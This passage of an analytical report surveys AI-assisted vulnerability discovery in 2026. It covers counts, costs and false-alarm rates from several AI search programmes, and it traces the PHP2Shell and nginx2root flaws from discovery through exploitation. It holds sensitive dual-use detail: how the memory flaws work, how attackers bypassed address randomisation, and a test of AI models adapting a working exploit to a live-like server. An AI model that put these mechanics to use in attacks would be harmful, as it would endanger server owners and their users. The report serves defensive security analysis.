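Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. After a month, these partners had counted more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare counted 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of these numbers because the partners keep the details private until users have had time to install fixes.

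More is public about Anthropic's own search of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with these totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to developers without that review | 3,225 |

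The firms judged 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed to be valid. That rate may not hold for the full list of 37,966 candidates, where it would give about 35,800 flaws, because the firms had reviewed only a sixth of the list and Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious. Anthropic also defines "valid" broadly, counting flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that the developers will probably never fix, for instance because normal use can't reach the code.

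The middle of the table shows a backlog. The firms had confirmed more than 4,000 findings, some of them duplicates, that had not gone to developers by that route. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that three totals fell in November because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

Unit 42 says that NOVA examined still more projects, 3,915 in two months, and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 85 of them, or 0.6%, matched anything in public records, and most of those matches appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA found the flaw. This is far below the rediscovery rates for Chromium and Firefox, where somebody else found about one flaw in twelve. Either a huge number of flaws or a lack of other searchers would explain the difference. Most of NOVA's targets were packages of under 10,000 lines,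 which few people had reason to study.

The total of 14,090 may count some flaws several times. Unit 42 lists 1,280 flaws in packages that other programs depend on and 4,141 "downstream exposures", cases where an application's own code can reach such a flaw. It does not make clear whether the total includes these exposures. Each exposure gives an attacker a separate program to attack, but fixing one package may remove several exposures at once.

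### Linux and the network stacks

Microsoft's search of the Linux kernel was narrower and relied more on people. MDASH examined selected parts of the kernel, and its findings led to 59 bug reports to the kernel's developers. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports 33 CVEs and 38 fixes that the developers had accepted. In eight cases, the team demonstrated an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. To use one of these exploits, an attacker would first need an account on the server or another flaw that provides one.

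One researcher and one intern did this work in three months, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*. The bugs were more than eight years old on average, and three vulnerabilities were over 20 years old. AI-assisted searches of nginx and PHP also found flaws at least a decade old.

The most complete accounts are of Forescout's study of ten TCP/IP stacks, which supplied the 99 confirmed flaws used earlier in the capture-recapture estimate. Pattern-matching tools first marked suspicious code, and Claude agents then examined whether an attacker could reach it. Help Net Security reports 362 initial findings. Removing duplicates left 312, and about two thirds of those failed testing and review, leaving 99.

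The table sets the main searches side by side. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Search | Code and time | Findings | Severity | Model cost per flaw | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6,000 files, two weeks | 112 reports, 22 CVEs | 14 high | — | Aggarwal and Singh |
| Firefox 150, Claude Mythos Preview | — | 271 vulnerabilities | — | — | Anthropic |
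| OpenBSD, Claude Mythos Preview | Two days | One 27-year-old fault and several dozen other issues | — | Some hundreds of dollars | Hindustan Times |
| Open-source software, Claude models | One year | 37,966 candidates, 6,009 judged valid out of 6,376 reviewed | — | — | Anthropic |
| Open-source software, NOVA | 3,915 projects, two months | 14,090 vulnerabilities | 29% or 40% high or critical | — | Unit 42 |
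| Linux kernel, MDASH | Selected parts, three months | 59 reports, 33 CVEs | 8 exploits giving local users full control | — | Zhang |
| TCP/IP stacks, Claude models | Ten stacks, about 90 hours | 362 initial, 312 distinct, 99 confirmed | 52% of the 66 new flaws high or critical | $12 to $23 | Help Net Security |
| Stolen company code, Mandiant | Two days | More than 100 vulnerabilities | Critical | — | Google Cloud |

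### What a finding costs

Forescout's cost per flaw depends on which expenses and findings are counted. Automated code inspection cost $935, or $2.58 for each initial finding. Total model costs, including tests that ran the software, were between $1,200 and $2,300. That is $12 to $23 for each of the 99 confirmed flaws, or $18 to $35 for each of the 66 new ones.

None of these figures includes anyone's wages. The analysis took about 10 hours of machine time, and validation took about 80 hours more. If a person worked all 80 at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the cost per confirmed flaw would rise to roughly $100. That still excludes the months spent building the system, writing its rules and preparing environments to run the software. An attacker would also have to do that work or copy it from someone who has.

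Forescout compares its 90 hours with about nine months of manual analysis in its earlier investigation. It did save time, but less than this comparison suggests, because the earlier project covered more stacks and its records supplied the scanning rules for the 90-hour effort.

OpenBSD's flaws cost far more to find than Forescout's. If "several dozen" means 40, the price was about $500 per issue, and some of those issues may not be vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview is an expensive model, which may explain some of the difference, but the difference also fits the search curve. Careful programmers had removed OpenBSD's easy flaws over decades, while few people had examined the software inside building controllers and medical devices. So Forescout's low price is a poor guide to the cost of finding the next flaw in nginx.

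### Why the totals aren't rates

Comparing the searches by flaws per project would be misleading, because that number depends heavily on which projects each search covered. NOVA found an average of 161 flaws per project in 17 PHP projects, many of them large web platforms, and 1.3 per project in 2,197 JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Leaving out the small packages would have multiplied its average without any change to the system.

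Companies also choose what to publish, and teams that search a program and find nothing rarely report it. Microsoft announced 16 Windows flaws that MDASH had found, including four critical ones that allow remote code execution. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that Microsoft gave neither the number of candidates behind those 16 nor the share that proved false. Microsoft did report zero false alarms in a test on a program with 21 planted flaws, but that is weak evidence of how MDASH performs on a codebase the size of Windows.

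The searches also differ in how much humans helped and in what counted as a confirmed flaw. Forescout's researchers could step in and guide the tests, whereas Unit 42 says nobody intervened in NOVA's work before a final review. For NOVA, a flaw was confirmed if a machine replayed the attack, and for Anthropic's reviewed findings, if a paid expert agreed. The Firefox search used the strictest of these standards, which required Mozilla itself to accept the flaw, and Mozilla accepted only a fifth of the reports.

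The number of flaws counted as "high severity" also depends on the scoring rules. Unit 42 scored its findings under two versions of the standard severity system. It rated 4,030 of them high or critical under version 3.1 and 5,600 under version 4.0.

How severe a finding is judged to be depends even more on who rates it than on which rules they use. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical in open-source software, and they agreed with the rating for 62.4% of them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's developers had scored. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the developers had rated 51.3% that way. Developers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so the gap may be wider for findings they thought too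 minor to announce.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, and he thinks AI tools are valuable for finding them. But he complains that Anthropic's records are inconsistent. When he wrote, the dashboard showed 421 fixed findings and the detailed ledger showed 202. The difference may be partly due to timing, because Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk.

### What reaches the developers

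According to Garrity, Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a vulnerability.

Five findings is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain why so few were real. If each had a 94% chance of being real, as in Anthropic's reviewed sample, two or fewer of the five would be real less than once in 500 tries. The curl findings must have differed from that sample, perhaps because no outside firm had filtered them first. Curl's code is also unusually well examined, and when few real flaws remain, false alarms make up a larger share of the findings.

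Other lists of raw findings look similar to curl's. PentesterLab (2026) describes a bot that two researchers spent five months building to hunt for flaws in web applications. About 80% of its raw findings were false. The researchers then added an agent whose only job was to disprove the findings, which cut the share to around 60%. After further checking, they submitted 126 reports, of which 35 (28%) duplicated flaws that others had reported. This is more evidence that hunters with similar tools search the same places.

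Some false reports are hard to recognise because the crash is real. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber tested zlib, a data-compression library used by many other programs, and made it crash. It then found that the crash happens only if the calling program misuses the library in an unrealistic way. A system that skipped this check would have reported a vulnerability, and a volunteer would have had to spend hours disproving it.

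Anthropic acknowledges that developers receive many poor AI-generated reports and that some have asked it to slow down. Yet by November almost two thirds of its own reports had gone out without outside review, in some cases because developers had asked for the raw findings. Delay can also make reports redundant. Garrity counted 18 findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes that in one of these cases AISLE, a company with its own AI search system, had found the flaw and supplied the fix. Linux developers call themselves "completely overwhelmed" as the number of CVEs nears 2,000 per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

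False alarms slow attackers down much less than defenders. An attacker can let a harness try every candidate on a private copy of the server and keep whatever works, without having to convince a developer, write a report or settle whether a flaw falls within a project's security policy. If 80% of findings were false, a list of 50 would still contain ten real flaws, and one good one may be enough. So the human bottleneck that Anthropic describes limits repair more than it limits an attacker's p₂.

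### What the searches miss

Researchers can test an AI search by checking how many known flaws it finds. Forescout's system found 40% of the flaws on its comparison list, while Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH found 96% of five years of confirmed flaws in one Windows component and all of them in another, the TCP/IP stack.

Better tools probably explain part of that gap. MDASH used more than 100 specialised agents, and Microsoft's experts can give it knowledge about Windows that no general model has. But a harness that Microsoft built for its own code might do worse on other organisations' code. Both tests also provide little evidence about the hardest flaws, because they include only flaws that somebody has found.

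The two studies use "logic" to describe different kinds of flaw, so the weakness of Forescout's system on faults of logic and design is compatible with the many logic flaws that NOVA found. An agent can recognise a missing permission check by its pattern, an entry point that leads to a sensitive operation with nothing in between. To see that a supposedly random number is too predictable, the agent must know what the rest of the system relies on it for. A flaw in the bookshop's refund policy would be harder still to find if nobody had written the policy down.

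Software without public source code is also harder to search, but only slightly. The tools first have to reconstruct a readable version of the program, which introduces errors and false alarms. In Forescout's study, inspecting such targets took about twice as long as inspecting source code and cost about six times as much, but inspecting source code cost only a few dollars, so a criminal could still afford it. The system still found seven device-specific flaws in the firmware of a wireless access point whose maker has gone out of business. One was an administrator login that owners can't change.

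Sometimes a search fails because the agent never opens the right file. PentesterLab describes a test by Eddie Zhang on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. The test used an unpublished flaw, so no model could have memorised it. An autonomous agent called Strix chose its own path through the code and missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Leading models found it on only some runs. A smaller model on Zhang's own machine found it every time when a simple program directed it through the code file by file.

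Almost every model recognised the flaw once it had the right file in front of it. Coverage of the code varied, and covering more of it takes more tokens. The file-by-file review used 120 million. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Mythos Preview costs $25 per million tokens read, so the same review with that model would cost at least $3,000 before any discount. Running the review on a machine the researcher already owns costs little more than the electricity. Zhang's harness later found an unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours. Both flaws require a login, so a stranger on the internet could not have used either directly.

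Unit 42's comparison of models gives an idea of how much a single search leaves behind. Several models searched the same 14 projects. The most productive found 235 confirmed flaws, of which no other model found 185. The least productive found 139, and 93 of those were its alone. These two models can therefore have had at most 46 flaws in common. The formula for counting fish then gives

**N ≥ 235 × 139 / 46 ≈ 710**

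Together the two models found between 328 and 374 flaws, so by this estimate they missed at least half. The estimate could be too high or too low, for the same reasons as the one for the TCP/IP stacks. A model may also, by chance, find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next, as happened with phpIPAM, so some of the flaws that only one model found might have turned up if the other had searched again.

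## Two server flaws followed from discovery to the open internet

The AI searches described so far end when someone confirms a flaw, well before anyone tries it on a stranger's server. Two cases from late 2026 go further. Researchers disclosed flaws in PHP in October and in nginx in November, and AI models had helped find flaws in both. Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws millions of times within about a day of the fix, but three weeks later only a handful of confirmed break-ins were known.

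### Half-built data in PHP

PHP answers web requests in worker processes that each handle one request after another. A memory limit stops any single request from using up the server's memory. *php2shell*, an account by the hosting company OVHcloud, explains that when a request exceeds the limit, PHP jumps straight to the end of that request, cleans up and moves on to the next.

The first of the two flaws, CVE-2026-109618, arises when the jump interrupts PHP before it has finished preparing a request. In a simplified example, PHP has set aside room for three form fields in a request to the online bookshop, but has filled in only one when the memory runs out. The clean-up code is written to handle three finished fields, so it treats whatever bytes are in the other two places as real data. In Dullien's vocabulary, the jump interrupts a transitory state before it can lead to a sane one, and the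 clean-up code then runs in a weird state. An attacker has some control over when the memory runs out, because visitors decide how large their requests are.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, comes from incomplete clean-up. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) explains that PHP can free the memory behind one request's internal data but keep using that data when the same worker handles a later request. The flaw is easiest to reach through a feature that tracks file upload progress, because that feature reads a visitor's session data before the website's own code starts.

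Researchers call the pair PHP2Shell, and each flaw has a severity score of 9.2. Both are in PHP itself, so the bookshop would be exposed even if its own code had no faults. An attacker might crash the site, read passwords and keys from the server's memory or, in some set-ups, run commands. OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* reports that almost every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012, has at least one of the flaws.

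### A known fault with no known attack

PHP's developers had noticed part of the problem two years earlier, after the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, commissioned an outside security audit in 2024. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, which relays the Foundation's review of the case, reports that a developer fixing the audit's findings saw signs of the out-of-memory fault. According to Cyprus Mail's *Websites down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026), the Foundation wrote that the issue was "theorized, but no concrete vectors were found". Other problems with a clear impact took priority.

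Repair was also difficult. Some proposed fixes risked breaking existing programs or making it easier to take a server offline, and others required changes to extensions that outsiders maintain. The security team wanted the developers to agree on one fix, and when they couldn't, the work stalled. The Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure" and plans to let its developers settle such disputes by majority vote. A small staff probably contributed to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

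So the developers had found the flaw but believed that p₃, the chance of turning it into an exploit, was close to zero. They had only a theory and more urgent faults to deal with, so they based this belief on the lack of a known attack, not on proof that none existed. The flaw belongs on Dullien's list of flaws that experts wrongly dismissed.

### Three finds in three weeks

On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP at the Foundation's request. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives people looking for flaws in open-source software access to OpenAI's models. According to Calif's timeline, which OKdiario relays, Calif researcher Ryan Austin found several routes of attack on 1 August. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August and sent a demonstration on 14 August. The PHP project confirmed the next day that the demonstration worked. Calif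 reported the second flaw on 21 August. It says it took control of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three widely used programs for running websites, without logging in.

Austin used GPT-5.6 Sol. In Fakti.bg's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability*, he says that AI can find such flaws but that "it also took a person like me" to understand this one. At first he wasn't sure whether the tool had made a mistake. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, adds that a human decided where to look and built on an earlier, similar bug. The search therefore took less work than starting from nothing, and the public accounts don't show how well the model would have done without that lead.

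OpenAI traced the same root cause on 11 August, the day of Calif's report, and the security company Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and says one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months. Google owns Wiz and sells Gemini, so the claim also promotes a Google product.

Three teams found the flaw within three weeks, after about 14 years in which nobody had reported a usable attack. That is hard to explain by luck. In the search model described earlier, either the chance of finding the flaw in one trial or the number of trials must have risen. Both probably did, since better AI models had arrived and several teams were using them to search PHP for flaws. The finds were less independent than they look, though, because Calif worked inside an OpenAI programme and all three teams had access to the same AI model. An attacker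 with that model could presumably have found the flaw too.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that OpenAI contrasts the two years in which people failed to resolve the fault with the two weeks that researchers using AI needed to exploit it. But PHP's developers were trying to repair the fault without breaking other people's software, while Calif was looking for a way to attack it. A fair comparison would need a skilled team that spent two weeks on an exploit without AI, and nobody has reported one. Wiz's Sagi Tzadik went further than OpenAI, telling WIRED that an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". He may be right, but his only evidence is that no human is known to have done it.

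The repair took 71 days from Calif's first report to the public fix, partly because it required large changes to PHP's core. More reports arrived in the meantime, including one from OpenAI on 18 September that described another route of attack. Between July and the Foundation's review, the security team also published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

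### The leak

The PHP project planned to publish the fix on 22 October at 14:00 UTC, after giving it to Linux distributors and other companies so that they could prepare updates. According to the Foundation's account in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the flaws' CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media at about 15:00 on 20 October. One person who posted them later apologised and said that a contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. In response to the leak, the project moved the release up by a day.

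Then more useful information got out. At about 20:00 Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The next morning Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, released images containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Anyone could compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what had changed. The Foundation sharply criticised Chainguard, but the company's chief executive defended the decision and said he had first consulted several researchers.

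A fix always gives attackers this kind of clue, so defenders lost only hours, not weeks, because of the early release. But most owners could not yet get an update during those hours, so PHP2Shell was a zero-day with a clue to how it worked already public.

### Attempts and successes

Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, before any of these leaks. That was four days before the fix and three before the CVE numbers spread. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reports that the tools involved seemed unable to succeed. The attacker may have heard about the flaw from one of the many organisations preparing for the release, or found it independently. Either way, p₂ was no longer zero for attackers by that date.

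The number of attempts then rose quickly. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by 22 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reports by WIRED and the Guardian. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reports that much of this was scanning for vulnerable servers or attempts to install malicious programs. Demonstration exploits that didn't work were also in circulation, and requests from a broken tool cause no break-ins. The count therefore measures how many people wanted to use the flaw and gives almost no information about p₅, the chance that an exploit works on a given machine.

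PHP2Shell disrupted many servers that no attacker had entered, because their owners reacted to the danger before anyone had proved it. The US National Security Agency advised organisations that couldn't update immediately to take their systems offline, and Britain's NCSC gave similar advice. In the UK, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution, and Australia's cyber security agency took down the website that carried its guidance on the flaws.

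The first confirmed successful attacks came on 24 October. Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI search company Perplexity, ran three honeypots with a vulnerable PHP version, and attackers executed commands on them 35 times. The attackers first read about 800 kilobytes of the server's memory, then used an address they found there to bypass address randomisation. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that a second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding. The recorded attacks used only the out-of-memory flaw.

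Karimi had made his honeypots easy to attack, partly by restricting each web server to a single worker process. All of an attacker's requests therefore reached the same process, which presumably made its memory easier to predict. The honeypots prove that criminals had a working exploit three days after the fix, but not how often it would succeed on other servers.

CISA had seen no exploitation on the day of the fix, but on 26 October it added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The agency named no victims, and a single real attack is enough for a listing.

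Three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Card said these mainly involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Many network devices use PHP, the web language with the flaw, for their administration pages. Such devices also tend to be identical, which fits Forrest's argument about uniform software, although there are too few cases to test it.

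The true number of break-ins could be much higher. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed cases "usually surface weeks or months later", once investigators have finished. An attacker who only reads passwords from memory leaves less evidence than one who installs a program. Japan's emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, warned owners that their servers could have been breached even if they found none of the traces it listed. Mass exploitation would be harder to hide than a few careful intrusions, because criminals who seize thousands of servers usually use them for something visible, such as sending spam. Three quiet weeks are therefore fair evidence against mass exploitation but very little evidence against a few careful intrusions.

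### How many servers were vulnerable

Two widely quoted counts of exposed servers differ by a factor of almost seven. The scanning service Censys found more than 34.4 million vulnerable PHP installations on 23 October. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) reports that VirusTotal, a Google-owned security service, found about 5.1 million machines running PHP of any version, 3.8 million of them with at least one attackable network port open. Both numbers may be right, because one machine can run several web services and appear many times in a count of installations.

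Neither number gives p₄, the share of servers with the right version and settings. Scanners rely on the version a server reports, which can make the count of vulnerable servers too high or too low. Linux distributors often add a fix to an old version without changing its number, so a repaired server may still look vulnerable. Other servers report no version and aren't counted. Many administrators turned off version reporting after the disclosure to hide the version from attackers, so if a later scan finds fewer vulnerable servers, some of the decline may come from hidden versions rather than repairs.

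Counting vulnerable servers by their PHP version can be far off, because a hosting company can repair old versions itself. OVHcloud repaired all fifteen PHP versions it offers, including eight for which the PHP project had released no fix. It says this protected more than six million websites on about 5,000 servers, or roughly 1,200 sites per server. A company of this size can close a flaw for many small shops at once, but customers of slower companies had to wait.

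Old versions of PHP are still a serious problem. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran unsupported versions, and that 7.7% of PHP sites still used version 5. It attributes much of this to PHP 7, but W3Techs' figures put only about 37% of PHP sites on versions 5 and 7 together. If both sources describe the same population, more than half of the sites on version 8 must be running 8.0 or 8.1, which are also unsupported. The PHP project made an exception for those two versions and for 7.4, and published the repaired source code. But the owner of a small bookshop is unlikely to build PHP from source, and would need a hosting company or distributor to do it.

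### What held the attackers back

There were not many break-ins, even though millions of machines ran a vulnerable version of PHP and criminals had an exploit. One reason is that PHP runs in several arrangements. With *mod_php*, it runs inside the Apache web server. With *PHP-FPM*, it runs in a separate pool of workers that receives requests from the web server. Other arrangements include FrankenPHP and LiteSpeed. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* lists what researchers had demonstrated in each arrangement.

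| Arrangement | Out-of-memory flaw | Leftover-data flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Apache with mod_php | Command execution, with default input and memory limits | Command execution |
| PHP-FPM | Affected according to the source code, no complete exploit | Command execution on an ordinary pool of workers |
| FrankenPHP and LiteSpeed | Affected according to the source code, no exploit | Affected according to the source code, no exploit |

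The empty cells in this table reflect the limits of the known exploits. PHP's developers warn that the last row does not mean those servers are immune. These limits can also be overcome quickly. Researchers at VulnCheck combined both flaws in an exploit that bypasses address randomisation, and the security company Trail of Bits claims to have one that works on stock configurations. The single worker on Karimi's honeypots is therefore better seen as something that made the criminals' exploit easier than as a requirement for exploiting the flaw.

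Memory layout is harder to overcome. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* notes that an attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP to run commands. Attackers therefore have to adapt the exploit to the natural diversity described earlier.

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested whether five AI models, each given the same working exploit, could adapt it to an isolated copy of a realistic server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. None of the three open models succeeded. GLM 5.3 could run commands on a local copy but had not broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the exploit's first stage, reading the server's memory.

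The test covers one target, and Hacktron sells AI security audits, but it comes closest to directly measuring how quickly AI can adapt an exploit for a real flaw. At the faster model's pace, one agent running continuously would adapt the exploit to about 2,500 different servers in a year. Many agents can run at once, and an exploit adapted to a common Linux package may work on every server that uses it. Differences between servers would then delay an attacker with a leading model by hours per variant. An attacker limited to an open model, or to their own skill, would find adapting the exploit much harder.

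Hacktron's researcher suspects that this gap between models partly explains why mass exploitation hasn't happened, since companies monitor and restrict the use of the strongest ones. If he is right, the protection will last only until open models catch up. He also argues that attackers have little economic incentive, because stolen customer data is hard to sell, they risk prison, and they can earn money more directly by stealing cryptocurrency or access to paid AI services. This would explain why attackers made little effort even where the exploit works, but it doesn't fit well with the millions of attempts, which show that many people were willing to try.

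Filters blocked some attacks too. Cloudflare turned on rules against the exploit about nine hours before the disclosure, including for customers on free plans, and OVHcloud's firewall was monitoring for attacks before the fix came out. These measures lower p₆. They catch known forms of the attack but may miss a new variant. PHP's temporary settings have the same weakness, and the project warns that they do not make a server safe. Shortly after the main release, the project also announced a third flaw, CVE-2026-115560, in fully updated versions. Exploiting it requires such an unusual combination of settings and application code that the developers left the fix for the next regular release.

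### Five flaws in nginx

Disclosures of server flaws continued through these weeks, including one in Java known as Java4Shell and one in the Apache web server. On 18 November several security companies published flaws in nginx. Xint, which sells an AI security platform, had found five and named them nginx2root. All five have a severity score of 9.2, but each requires different settings. The table lists these settings, along with version numbers from Hacktron.

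| Flaw | What the server must have turned on | First affected version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-123007 | HTTP/2 | 1.9.5 |
| CVE-2026-123633 | HTTP/2 with requests forwarded to another server, and a worker that is short of free connections | 1.19.7 |
| CVE-2026-121810 | HTTP/3, in Xint's attack with requests forwarded to another server | 1.25.0 |
| CVE-2026-123634 | Forwarding to an address that depends on the request, plus a secondary request that looks the address up | 0.6.18 |
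| CVE-2026-113425 | The mail proxy, in Xint's attack with particular login settings | 0.5.33 |

HTTP/2 is a version of the web's protocol that carries many requests over one connection. Each side keeps a tally of how much data the other is ready to receive. iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug* explains how an attacker can use CVE-2026-123007 to push nginx's tally past its limit, so the server copies data beyond the memory set aside for it. The code dates from 2015. In the other four flaws, nginx uses memory after freeing it.

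The flaws require these settings however good the exploit is. An nginx server without HTTP/2 is safe from the first two flaws, even against a skilled attacker. p₄ differs greatly among the five flaws because HTTP/2 is common on ordinary websites, while few servers combine the settings required for CVE-2026-123634. The score is 9.2 in both cases.

Several teams found the two HTTP/2 flaws. Help Net Security credits researchers at Rapid7, Wiz, Ikotas Labs, Palo Alto Networks and Metnir alongside Xint, though not every team reported both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX* adds that some of the teams said they had used AI models and worked with OpenAI. Only Xint disclosed the other three flaws, probably because teams look first at the code that most servers use.

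The capture-recapture formula, used to estimate fish populations, fails badly here. Xint found five flaws and Wiz found two of the same five, so the formula estimates a total of 5 × 2 / 2 = 5, with none left to find. Yet F5, which maintains nginx, fixed five further flaws in the same releases. Those flaws may be less serious, but they show that when teams search the same promising code, the overlap in their findings can make it look as if few flaws remain.

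Xint says its automated platform found four of its five flaws "without human guidance". This is a much stronger claim than Austin makes about his own work on PHP, and no outsider has confirmed it. Xint doesn't say that the platform also built the exploits unaided.

According to Xint's count in Cybernews' *Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX*, nginx's security advisories listed two new vulnerabilities in 2025 and 26 in 2026 before these five. Much of the affected code is years old, so the increase came mainly from more people searching with better tools. Like the Firefox counts, it shows that heavily reviewed code still held many flaws, but not how many remain.

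### One exploit's limits and the flaw's

Rapid7 published a working exploit for CVE-2026-123007 on the day of disclosure, but it is hard to use. It needs about 128 gigabytes of traffic over a single connection, and nginx closes the connection after an hour, so the attacker must sustain about 284 megabits per second. The exploit works only on builds for one common type of processor, because it relies on how their standard library copies memory. It also has to recover memory addresses from the server's replies to get past address randomisation. A proxy in front of nginx that handles HTTP/2 itself will probably stop the exploit.

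A small bookshop's connection might be too slow for the attack to finish, and a large company might notice the traffic. But most of these obstacles apply only to the method Rapid7 described, so its description alone doesn't show that p₅ is tiny. Rapid7's Stephen Fewer wrote that other methods "may be viable" but that he knew of none. On the same day, Wiz announced that it had defeated address randomisation and reliably executed commands on nginx serving only stored files. Wiz hasn't released its exploit, and Xint is withholding its own, so outsiders can't yet check how reliable either is or how much traffic it needs.

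Attackers can do at least what the published exploit does, since anyone can copy it. An AI agent that can adapt an exploit might also look for a less demanding version. PHP2Shell has already been developed further once, when two weeks of work turned an idea without a "concrete vector" into an exploit.

A successful attack on nginx gives the attacker only the limited rights of a worker process. Xint took full control of the machine with a separate Linux kernel flaw that had no fix when Xint disclosed it. The same flaw let the researchers break out of a container and take over its host. Whether an attacker can reach this flaw depends on the kernel's settings, so the chance of a complete takeover depends on those settings as well as on the nginx attack succeeding.

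On 19 November, a day after the nginx flaws were disclosed, Help Net Security reported no evidence that anyone had used them in a real attack. That is a much weaker statement than the similar one about PHP after three weeks. An AI-based platform had also found an nginx flaw from May 2026, and the flaw's discoverers published an exploit alongside the details. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first attempts to exploit it three days later. VulnCheck counted about 5.7 million exposed servers with a possibly vulnerable version but expected far fewer to be exploitable, because the flaw needs a particular setting and command execution also required address randomisation to be off.

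The lack of reported attacks on the first day also doesn't show that the flaws had never been exploited before. Xint had no evidence of earlier attacks but could not rule them out, given how long some of the flaws had existed. A careful spy who knew of the HTTP/2 flaw in 2020 would have had good reason to use it rarely.

Scanners will also have trouble tracking the repair. *Free NGINX2root scanner*, a page by the vendor Pentest-Tools, states that its tool can't detect repaired packages that keep their old version number, most of the settings in the table, or a server behind a proxy. It can only confirm HTTP/2 on unencrypted connections, which few public websites use for their pages. An owner can also wrongly believe a server is safe, because installing the new nginx and reloading its settings leaves the old program running in memory until someone restarts it. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS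 Technology Institute, a training and research body, expects that large organisations won't update all their nginx servers before more exploits appear.

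## What records of real attacks show

PHP2Shell and nginx2root made the news within hours, so security companies were watching for attacks on them. Few other flaws get that much attention. For most of the tens of thousands published each year, attacks enter the public record only if someone happens to notice and report them.

### Who notices an attack

Some evidence comes from *incident response*, the investigation of a break-in after the victim has discovered it. Verizon's breach report draws on such cases. According to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, a share 55% higher than a year earlier, which implies a rise from about 20%. Investigators can often reconstruct what an attacker did on each machine, but they see only break-ins that victims noticed, so the statistics would omit a spy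 who copied the online bookshop's customer list without leaving a trace.

Honeypots record attacks as they arrive, including failed ones. However, they cover only the software their operators chose to install, and an attacker targeting a particular ministry has no reason to touch them.

Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities combine reports from many observers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year, and 79 sources were each the first to report at least one. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was first for 70 flaws, and CISA for 19. VulnCheck's own honeypots recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws, only 12 of which were on CISA's list. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that CISA's free list is incomplete, but its own honeypots also missed about seven eighths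 of the flaws in its catalogue.

A flaw can enter a catalogue after a single attack, so the catalogue doesn't show how many victims the flaw had or how many servers the attack failed on.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

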